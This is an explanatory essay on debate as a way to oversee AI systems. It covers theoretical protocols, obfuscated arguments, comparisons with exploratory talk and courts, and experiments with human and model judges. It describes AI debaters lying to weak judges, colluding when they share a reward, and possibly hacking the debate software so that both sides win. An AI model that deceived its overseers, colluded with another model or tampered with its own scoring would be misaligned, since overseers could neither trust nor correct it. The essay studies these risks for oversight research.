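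Making the liar commit to an answer also helps the honest debater, who then knows what to refute. If the liar claims that a 3 is an 8, the honest debater can choose the pixels that are the strongest evidence against an 8, instead of trying to rule out every wrong digit with the same few pixels.

Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was especially easy. Irving and colleagues suspect that these lies worked because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had ink.

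This experiment tests the tree argument under favourable conditions. The debaters weren't trained, but used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and scored them with the judge, so they could compute exactly how the judge would react. The results show that a classifier can do better with a few pixels chosen in debate than with a few random ones. They provide no evidence about human judges or about arguments in words.

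### One pixel of a cat

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate.

Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the picture shows a dog, can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to explain those spots too, and the argument continues until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win the debate.

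A single pixel is enough because most claims never need checking. If Alice lies about a colour, Bob can expose her by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie once the players knew the game, and the honest side usually won, but they played only informally and reported no counts.

The game works well because every dispute ends in something the judge can see for herself. Irving and colleagues grant that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether a debate of two or three steps changes the bias.

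### When the evidence has to be weighed together

One bad number settled the prime-counting debate, but for many questions no single fact is enough. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this case with a simple model they call feature debate. The world consists of many separate features, and each statement truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates her beliefs correctly but stops listening after a fixed number of statements.

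They show that the truth wins if each debater can make enough statements to reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. With one fewer statement, the result can be very poor. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. The judge can't see the lamp, and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Each debater can make two statements. The honest one reveals the positions of two switches, and its opponent describes the carpet. The third switch could still be up or down, so the judge still thinks there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on.

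If the judge had started out nearly sure that every switch was down, her opinion would have been just as useless but much less stable. Each raised switch would surprise her and reverse her view, and she would be confident every time.

Other questions are unfair to one side. To show that all ten bolts on a wheel are tight, an honest debater has to go through all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. In an ordinary debate the honest side could reply, "Then name a loose one", but debaters in the model can't. Kovařík and Carey believe that such broad claims, which commit a debater to something the judge can test later, are critical to the success of debate. They also describe a stalling tactic in which a debater raises a fact that looks damaging and takes several statements to explain away, so that the honest side runs out of turns.

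Debate does better when each piece of evidence is independent of the others, and the error in a short debate then comes from the evidence each side still had left to present. Suppose a buyer is undecided about a car, so the odds that it is a good choice are 1 to 1. Three facts in its favour would each double the odds, and one fact against it would divide them by four. All four together give odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability. If each debater can make only one statement, the odds come to 2 × ¼ = ½, or 33%, and the buyer wrongly turns the car down. With three statements each, the debater against the car runs out of objections and the buyer ends at 67%.

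According to Kovařík and Carey, a debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last. In their model, when the judge would end at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, optimal debaters might give any answer in between, and at least one of those answers must be 20 points or more from the truth. But the absence of a gap doesn't show that the outcome is accurate. For example, the buyer in the one-statement debate ends at 33% whichever debater goes first.

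### Probabilities and unfamiliar concepts

Irving and colleagues suggest handling scattered evidence by having one debater summarize all of it and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts add up, as the counts of primes did, but they aren't sure that it works in general. Even the average of a large set of figures is awkward, because the debaters have to compute averages for smaller and smaller groups and describe each group in a way the judge can follow.

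Chance events cause a different problem. Suppose Alice simulates a share price that is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and presents a run in which it rises twenty days in a row. Each rise is plausible, so Bob can't point to a wrong step, yet the whole run has a probability of about one in a million. Bob could win here by counting the rises, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a test always exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* stops Alice from choosing the outcomes by having both debaters supply a random number without knowing the other's. The two numbers together decide each chance event.

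Debaters also need a reason to state probabilities honestly. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) solves this by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Compared with the honest answer, and using logarithms to base 2, the exaggeration gains about 0.03 points when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12. The rule helps only if the judge eventually finds out whether the claim was true.

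Some arguments depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says one lemma contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows to a single inference. The debaters agree that an object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the object is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't blame an earlier step either, because she said this was the first mistake.

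Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether real people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. The method also relies on the formal rules of mathematics. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody has formalised, such as the sincerity of an apology, and a judge can't check those inferences by their form. A judge who has never learned to reason about probability has a similar problem, so a debater has to convince her that such reasoning is sound before using it.

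### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he could tell which half was wrong. Suppose he had looked up the total, 6, in a table but could not test individual numbers. He would have to guess at each halving and would reach the bad number, 15, one time in 16. With a million numbers and one mistake, his chance would be one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument like this obfuscated. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of its many steps are flawed. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

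Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows to be the product of smaller factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors. It picks a size X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors, which is far beyond anyone's ability. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist.

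There is also a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a related claim A that sounds like something an honest debater would say and is about 50% likely to be true. It then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false (the second if A is true, the first if not). The debater can split each of them again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false, and an honest opponent has no idea which one it is.

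Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every puzzle they were studying, including questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. They had already changed the rules to counter other tricks, for example by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute, which discouraged endless repetition. None of these changes solved the problem. They support their findings with worked examples but give no measurement of how often the tactic beats honest debaters.

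The honest arguments in these debates were long and fragile too, so judges could not solve the problem by learning to distrust long, fragile arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of the honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the argument complete. An error in any of many places would have undermined the whole argument. To side with the honest debater on a single small claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to expect. A dishonest debater can also respond to any honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

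The judge also cannot ask whether the argument matches how the debater reached its belief. Experts often rely on intuitions from long experience, so an honest expert may need to construct a different argument from scratch to convince a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in a claim far more often than they could write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same gap for AI systems, whose own computation may be quite short while the version that people could judge is too long to produce.

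The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE. For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust only much smaller arguments, roughly those a debater could write out in full for somebody to check.

### Rules for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by covering only questions that have a full, checkable argument short enough to write out. The opponent has time to go through all of it before naming the step that the judge will check. The honest debater can win without much more work than answering the question takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so if an AI system drafted a legal contract, people would have to examine the same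 number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

The paper extends this to questions people disagree on. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree the study has a clear flaw. If the opponent disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

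The number of human ratings needed depends on how sensitive the final conclusion is to errors in estimating human judgment, which the paper measures by a number K. If every estimate is within one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K points. The number of ratings grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Proofs often use much larger constants than practice requires, but even a number of ratings that stays constant as arguments get longer can still be more than anyone could collect. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately.

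Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for arguments too long to write out. One debater breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this avoids obfuscated arguments if small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. The guarantee allows wrong results on a small fraction of questions. It also ensures only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may be complicated and different for each strategy.

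*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her view, and that 66 of them do. If most of them don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. But if Alice claims that exactly 50 of the 99 support her, being wrong about just one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Bob can win by showing that her claim is too sensitive to small errors.

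The paper measures this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice's answer is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another false claim, so a debate with d rounds catches her with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 200 repetitions would catch her about 96% of the time. Each repetition ends in one human judgment, so this would take 200 judgments, while checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, if every claim had 99 parts. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

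The drawback is that this doesn't help honest arguments that are fragile. If all 1,024 steps of a proof have to be correct, ρ is 1,024. Alice could split the proof in two at each of ten rounds, which brings ρ down to 2, but 2¹⁰ is again 1,024. The paper regards the restriction as natural for arguments that depend on imprecise human judgment, since a case that fails if any one judgment is wrong should arouse suspicion. That seems reasonable for a review of 99 papers, but it is less reassuring for the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also fragile.

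Better rules of the same kind won't remove this limit, because the paper proves that any protocol that can only ask the judge questions and use the answers needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments. Some famous results about checking proofs avoid such limits by using the checking program's code, but human judgment has no code that anyone can read. The paper leaves open whether Bob's own ability could help, since its protocol hardly uses it. It also cites July 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi in which a single AI system proves its claims without an opponent, under a similar condition that a few wrong judgments can't change the result. So where arguments are robust enough for the guarantee to hold, random checks may do much of what the 2018 proposal relied on a skilled rival to do.

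The 2026 protocol treats the judge's answer to the last small question as correct. The 2023 protocol allows for answers that vary at random, but leaves open what happens if the judge gets certain kinds of question wrong every time.

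## How debate differs from people thinking a question through together

In the holiday debate, a debater loses if it switches its answer to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. But they design the rules for fully trained debaters, which would already have opened with their best answer.

In the meantime, making a debater lose if it switches positions teaches it to look further ahead. The rule also keeps a dishonest debater from dropping each claim as soon as its opponent refutes it.

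A debater that is still learning can have an incentive to defend its own mistakes. Suppose the debater arguing for Alaska notices halfway through that it misread the price of a flight. If it admits the mistake, it may lose the debate, while defending the mistake gives it some chance of winning. Irving and colleagues describe a variant that removes this incentive by treating each statement as the work of a separate agent with its own reward. An agent then gains nothing by defending an error made by an earlier agent on its side. But the judge has to decide who did better at each step, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

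People can imitate debaters at the end of training by taking moves back. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a debate at OpenAI in which the debaters could rewind and try another line of argument, to get the best transcript they could. That debate took many hours, so the organisers of a later one banned rewinding.

### Exploratory talk

Education researchers have written rules for almost the opposite of debate. In *Ground Rules for Talk*, Mercer and Page define exploratory talk as discussion that lets a group understand and solve a problem together. According to Cook, Major and colleagues in *Classroom Dialogue and Learning*, participants in such talk criticise each other's ideas constructively, share the relevant information they have, and ask for and give reasons.

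Cook and colleagues trace the term to a 1992 classification by Dawes, Fisher and Mercer, which also includes disputational and cumulative talk. In cumulative talk, people build on each other's remarks without criticising them. The education researcher Wegerif illustrates disputational talk with two boys who contradict each other over a video game until one declares himself the winner. Wegerif describes their unspoken rules as always disagreeing, trying to win and never admitting that they learned anything from each other.

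AI debaters follow nearly the same rules as the boys. The main difference is that they have to convince a judge, so they have to give reasons and can't just contradict each other.

Debaters, however, have no duty to share all the information they have. If the Bali debater has read a flood warning for Bali, it can leave the warning out, and the judge may never learn of it if the opponent hasn't read it too. In exploratory talk, it would mention the warning. Thinking aloud is also risky in a debate, because the opponent can attack a half-formed thought even if it would have led to something useful. Wegerif observes that a child in a competitive classroom may hear an invitation to speak as an invitation to be judged and found inadequate, while a collaborative class welcomes half-formed thoughts.

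T'Sas and Daems reviewed the research on exploratory talk and report that studies have often found positive effects on thinking, language and social skills. These findings are a good reason to use it in schools but weaker evidence for using it to supervise AI systems, because pupils working on a problem together rarely have a reason to mislead each other.

### Inquiry, deliberation, debating contests and courts

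In *Commitment in Dialogue*, Walton and Krabbe (1995) sort conversations by what the participants are trying to do. In an inquiry, they try to establish whether something is true, accepting only what they have shown so far. In a deliberation, they have to decide what to do. In a persuasion dialogue, they disagree, and each tries to convince the other from premises the other accepts.

The holiday debate mixes deliberation and persuasion. The judge is deliberating about where to go, and the debaters are trying to persuade the judge, not each other. Neither debater gains anything by being convinced. They need to argue from premises the judge accepts, and if the judge is silent, they have to guess what those are.

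The table compares the usual practice in debate with that in three other settings.

| | AI debate | Exploratory talk | Debating contest | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a speaker change position? | No, switching loses | Yes | No | Lawyers can't, but their clients can settle or plead guilty |
| Must speakers answer every point? | No | They answer each other's questions | Yes, or they lose marks | No, but silence on a point can hurt |
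| Can one exposed flaw decide the matter? | Yes | No, the group can repair the idea | Rarely | It can sink a prosecution |
| Who chooses the sides? | The debaters, except in most experiments | Nobody has a fixed side | Usually the organisers | The parties' interests |
| Does the listener take part? | It depends on the rules | Everyone takes part | No | Jurors mostly listen, then discuss the case |

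Irving and colleagues find legal argument an especially useful comparison because expert witnesses have to explain their subject to judges and juries who don't know it. They suggest that knowing when courts reach the truth would help in designing debates. But courts have more than the opposing lawyer to deter lies. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, and each side may have to hand over documents that hurt its case, while a debater who lies risks only losing the debate.

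Criminal courts also deliberately place the burden of proof on the prosecution, so a gap in its case can be enough for an acquittal. Debate has no such burden. If both debaters make a mistake, the one whose mistake is exposed is likely to lose, even with the better answer. This does little harm if honest debaters are good enough to avoid flawed arguments. With weaker debaters, a true answer can lose because of one careless sentence that a group of colleagues would have corrected.

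### Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

In debate, a person judges arguments she didn't produce. Mercier and Sperber's theory in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) implies that this is a sensible division of labour. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could convince others and decide when to be convinced themselves. This would explain why people look for reasons that support their own side and settle for weak ones, since a speaker can wait for an objection before trying harder. Listeners should be more demanding, because someone who accepted every argument would be easy to exploit.

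One piece of evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Solvers must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. They need E and 7, because only those two could turn out to pair a vowel with an odd number. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

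Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the difference between making and judging arguments more directly. People solved reasoning problems and justified their answers. They then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their original answer was wrong.

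The evolutionary part of the theory is disputed. In the commentary *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Evans replied that imagining possibilities and planning for them would have given our ancestors a greater advantage than arguing did. Debate needs only the psychological claim that people judge other people's arguments fairly well, so it doesn't depend on who is right about evolution.

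The card puzzle is a favourable case for that claim because anyone who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the rest, which isn't possible with a question like whether Bali is better than Alaska. Mercier and Sperber also accept that discussion among people who already agree tends to make their views more extreme, because nobody raises objections.

The theory is partly encouraging for a judge who only listens. Trouche and colleagues' participants read arguments alone, with nobody to question, and still rejected many bad ones. But people solving the card puzzle in a group can say "I don't follow", and the speaker can try again. A silent judge depends on the opposing debater to raise her objection, and neither debater will raise it if it comes from a misunderstanding they don't suspect.

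Judges can also talk a debate through together, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests might work better than taking a majority vote. The paper cites a 2018 data-collection project by Chen and colleagues in which the same people argued and judged. They first answered alone, and pairs who disagreed then discussed the question and could change their answers.

### Two expert debates at OpenAI

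The honest debater lost OpenAI's informal debate about computational complexity because of a misunderstanding it couldn't see. The question was whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer.

For the next debate, the organisers let the judge interrupt. Each debater could quote one true sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether any combination of inputs makes a circuit output "true". The liar claimed that a known method, Shor's algorithm, takes about N² steps for N inputs. The honest debater said that no method that fast exists and that the number of steps grows exponentially, citing a quantum search method called Grover's algorithm.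 With 100 inputs, N² is 10,000, while Grover's algorithm takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion.

The judge's interruptions exposed a similar misunderstanding. The honest debater had said that quantum computers can't solve a certain version of the problem, which confused the judge, who thought the dispute was only about how long solving it takes. The debater explained that "can solve" meant "can solve in N² steps." The judge also chose which of two topics to pursue, and told the liar that a vague appeal to the strangeness of quantum physics was weaker than one would expect from someone with a good argument.

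The debate eventually narrowed to one step of the liar's supposed algorithm. A quantum state assigns each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes' sizes give the probabilities. The liar said that each step takes some amount from one amplitude and adds the same amount to another. The honest debater used its quotation for the rule that the probabilities must always add up to 1. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to only 0.98. The liar replied that a measurement after each step corrects the total, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement.

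All the judges identified the liar, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents the debate as an illustration, not as data. The debate also shows how far real debaters can be from optimal play. At one point the judge asked both debaters for a calculation. The honest one admitted to never having done it and said it would require an adjournment, but the debate went on without the calculation. Two colleagues discussing the question would probably have stopped to work it out.

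### Why the debaters don't share a reward

If it helps to let the judge join in, it might also help to let the debaters work together. But debaters that share a reward could collude.

Suppose each debater earns a point whenever the judge believes both of them. The Bali debater invents a two-week passport service, and the Alaska debater confirms that it exists. The judge believes them, and both score. If the Alaska debater had exposed the lie, the judge would have stopped believing one of them, and neither would have scored. The debaters can learn to do this without planning it, because if they happen to back up each other's claims during training, the reward makes them more likely to do it again.

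In a zero-sum game, exposing the lie takes the win from the Bali debater and gives it to the Alaska debater, so the two can't both gain by agreeing to keep quiet. This holds only while the rewards are zero-sum. Irving and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable debater might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides always win.

A zero-sum reward also can't help when both debaters believe the same falsehood. Two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so both may miss the error.

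### Letting the models settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a cooperative method. The method draws on human mediation and on double crux, a technique in which people look for the specific point their disagreement depends on.

Jiang and colleagues had two AI models, the advisers, answer multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests, and kept 620 cases in which exactly one adviser was right. Under the cooperative rules, each adviser read the other's reasoning, listed every conflict between them and said whose argument was stronger on each. It then either kept its answer or adopted the other one. The advisers repeated this until they agreed, for at most five rounds. Under the debate rules, each adviser had to defend its first answer for all five rounds. A much weaker model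 then acted as judge and chose the final answer. No people acted as judges, and none of the models was trained for the task.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three tests and two model judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Two independent advisers | Debate | Cooperation | Stronger adviser's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
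| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average of both pairs | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, test and judge, and in eight of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. On average, the debates helped these judges choose between the two advisers' answers no better than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. Reading two independent opinions also worked better than debate. Part of cooperation's lead therefore comes from how badly debate did.

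On average, always taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have worked slightly better than cooperation. To check that the weaker adviser wasn't simply giving way to the stronger one, Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each adviser was right about half the time. Cooperation still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations.

The advantage depends on how weak the judge is. Jiang and colleagues' analysis comes down to roughly this formula:

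judge's accuracy ≈ P(advisers agree on the truth) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In a debate the advisers never agree, so accuracy is just q. Suppose that cooperating advisers agree on the truth in 60% of cases, agree on a falsehood in 36% and still disagree in 4%. A judge who can only guess between two answers has q = 50%, and scores 62% with cooperation and 50% with debate. A better judge with q = 75% scores 63% with cooperation and 75% with debate. The experiment showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers. Cooperation was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with the stronger ones.

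Even a weak judge can do well in a debate when a flaw is easy to check. In one puzzle, the advisers had to make 24 out of 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. GPT-4o kept defending an answer but gave only one equation for it, 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. Claude pointed out that this omits a 7 and offered (3 + 3/7) × 7 instead. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, picked Claude's answer.

### Agreeing on a falsehood

Cooperating advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so it hardly affected the result. Its verdicts were as accurate as the advisers' shared answers, and that accuracy was sometimes low.

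GPT-4o and Claude did worst on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three tests. After they cooperated, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right on only 38.6% of these questions, compared with 58.0% when it read their independent opinions. Since the judge accepted nearly every agreed answer, the advisers must have agreed on a wrong one about six times in ten. One adviser had started with the right answer each time but gave it up during the cooperation, which left the judge with no sign that the agreed answer was in doubt.

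The advisers' stated confidence would have given little warning that an answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75, "medium" as 0.5 and "low" as 0.25, and scored each by its squared distance from 1 if the answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer therefore scores 0.5625 with "high" confidence and 0.25 with "medium". When advisers kept or adopted a wrong answer, their average scores were between 0.41 and 0.55, so they must have said "high" at least half the time. GPT-4o also changed its answer in 86% of its moves, which looks more like the uncritical agreement of cumulative talk than like exploratory talk. On the one test where Jiang and colleagues told the advisers to seek agreement or to resist it, the instructions made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%.

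The experiment supports cooperation when the models are trying to be right and the judge is too weak to follow their arguments. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that dishonest models would make both methods similarly vulnerable, but they didn't test dishonest advisers, and cooperation may be more vulnerable than debate. A dishonest adviser who is cooperating has to convince only its partner, because the judge then accepts almost anything the two agree on. In a debate, the partner keeps objecting whether or not it is convinced, which gives the judge a chance to notice the lie.

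They also compared the two methods without training, but the argument for forbidding debaters to switch sides depends on what training is supposed to produce. An untrained model that changes its mind may have learned something, and a rule against switching prevents it from using what it learned. We don't yet know whether cooperation would still do better than debate if the debaters were trained to find each other's errors. Training the cooperating models would bring back the collusion problem, because a reward for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts would be just as large if the models agreed on something false and the judge accepted it.

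## Do human judges become more accurate after a debate?

The comparison of debate with cooperation measured how often model judges chose the right answer. The 2018 proposal relies on human judges, so it matters more whether people judge more accurately with a debate than without one. This is hard to test because developers want debate for questions whose answers nobody can look up, but an experimenter can count correct verdicts only if somebody already knows the answers.

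### What a good test needs

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests starting with questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge can't. It lists nine requirements for a task, the last two of which are desirable but not essential.

| Requirement | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Without it, nobody can count correct verdicts |
| The false answer is plausible | If it isn't, honesty wins however poor the judge is |
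| The debaters know more than the judge | If they don't, one might as well just ask the judge |
| The full argument is too long for the debate | If it fits, the honest debater can write out a proof and ignore the opponent |
| The judge can check some facts | Without any, a lie looks the same as the truth |
| Nothing except the argument gives the liar away | People's hesitation or tone may betray a lie, but an AI system's may not |
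| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | With too few, chance could explain the result |
| The task involves a known bias | This shows whether debate weakens the bias or strengthens it |
| The task is realistic | The result is then more likely to hold for science, ethics and other intended uses |

Some of these requirements conflict. Choices between gambles would be a good test of bias because psychologists have studied them in detail, but they can leave a dishonest debater with few plausible arguments. For example, suppose the choice is between a certain $2 and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. An honest debater can show in one line that the gamble is worth 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20 on average.

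The game about a photograph of a cat or dog has a different weakness. The judge could spot a human liar without weighing any arguments, by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can describe what is there, while the liar has to invent details quickly.

Researchers want to know whether honesty is the winning strategy. But even when a task meets every requirement, an experiment shows only whether honesty beat the particular liars who took part, and more practised liars might do better.

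### What to compare a debate with

If judges are right 75% of the time after a debate, that is impressive if they would otherwise have guessed, but disappointing if they would have scored 80% unaided. One useful baseline is therefore the accuracy of judges who get no help, or of the same judges before the debate.

Debate has to do more than beat unaided judges, because ordinary conversation with an AI assistant can already do that. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people working unaided.

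Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge can question the consultant and knows there is a 50% chance that the consultant is defending the wrong answer. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that judges in both conditions had the same amount to read.

If half the consultants are dishonest, a judge who believes all of them scores 50%, the same as a judge who knows nothing about the subject and ignores the consultant. To do better, a judge has to notice when the consultant is lying. If she is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones, she scores 75%.

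Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, where a model may learn to sound right without being right. But a real assistant might give the correct answer 90% of the time, and a judge who trusted it completely would then score 90%. Debate's advantage over consultancy shows that an opponent helps when the adviser is wrong half the time, but not that debate beats an assistant who is usually right.

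### Arguments about a story the judge can read

Early tests with human judges found no benefit. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer or a wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge in a pilot group chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

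The 194 judges in the main experiment had 90 seconds per question, with the story open. For each question, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotes, or the story with both the quotes and the opposing arguments. Depending on how Parrish and colleagues had picked the wrong answer, judges were right on 63% to 70% of questions with only the story, 72% to 74% with the quotes, and 68% to 72% with the quotes and arguments. The quotes improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further. In a survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

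In that study, neither writer responded to the other, so a misleading argument went unanswered. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had new writers attack the existing arguments. One question was about an alien ship that wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed. The false answer was that the ship was taking them to bounty hunters, and the writer defending it claimed that a character had hinted at this. A new writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

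On average, the replies didn't help the judges, although that kind of exchange should. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% with only the story and quotes, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% when they also saw arguments and replies. When the researchers raised the penalty for mistakes, judges declined more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

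Neither study fully meets the table's requirement that debaters know more than the judge. The writers knew the stories better, but judges could read the stories themselves and use the quotes to decide where to look. The results suggest that arguments add little for a judge who can search the evidence, but they are weaker evidence about a judge who can't.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotes they chose, which the software marked as genuine. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Since the stories were fictional and unfamiliar, judges began with almost no idea which answer was correct. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

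After debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

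Under the scoring rule, which penalized extra rounds, a judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so those who talked to a human consultant did worse on average than if they had said 50% at the start.

The mistakes help explain the gap. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an honest opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they notice it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument the honest debater made.

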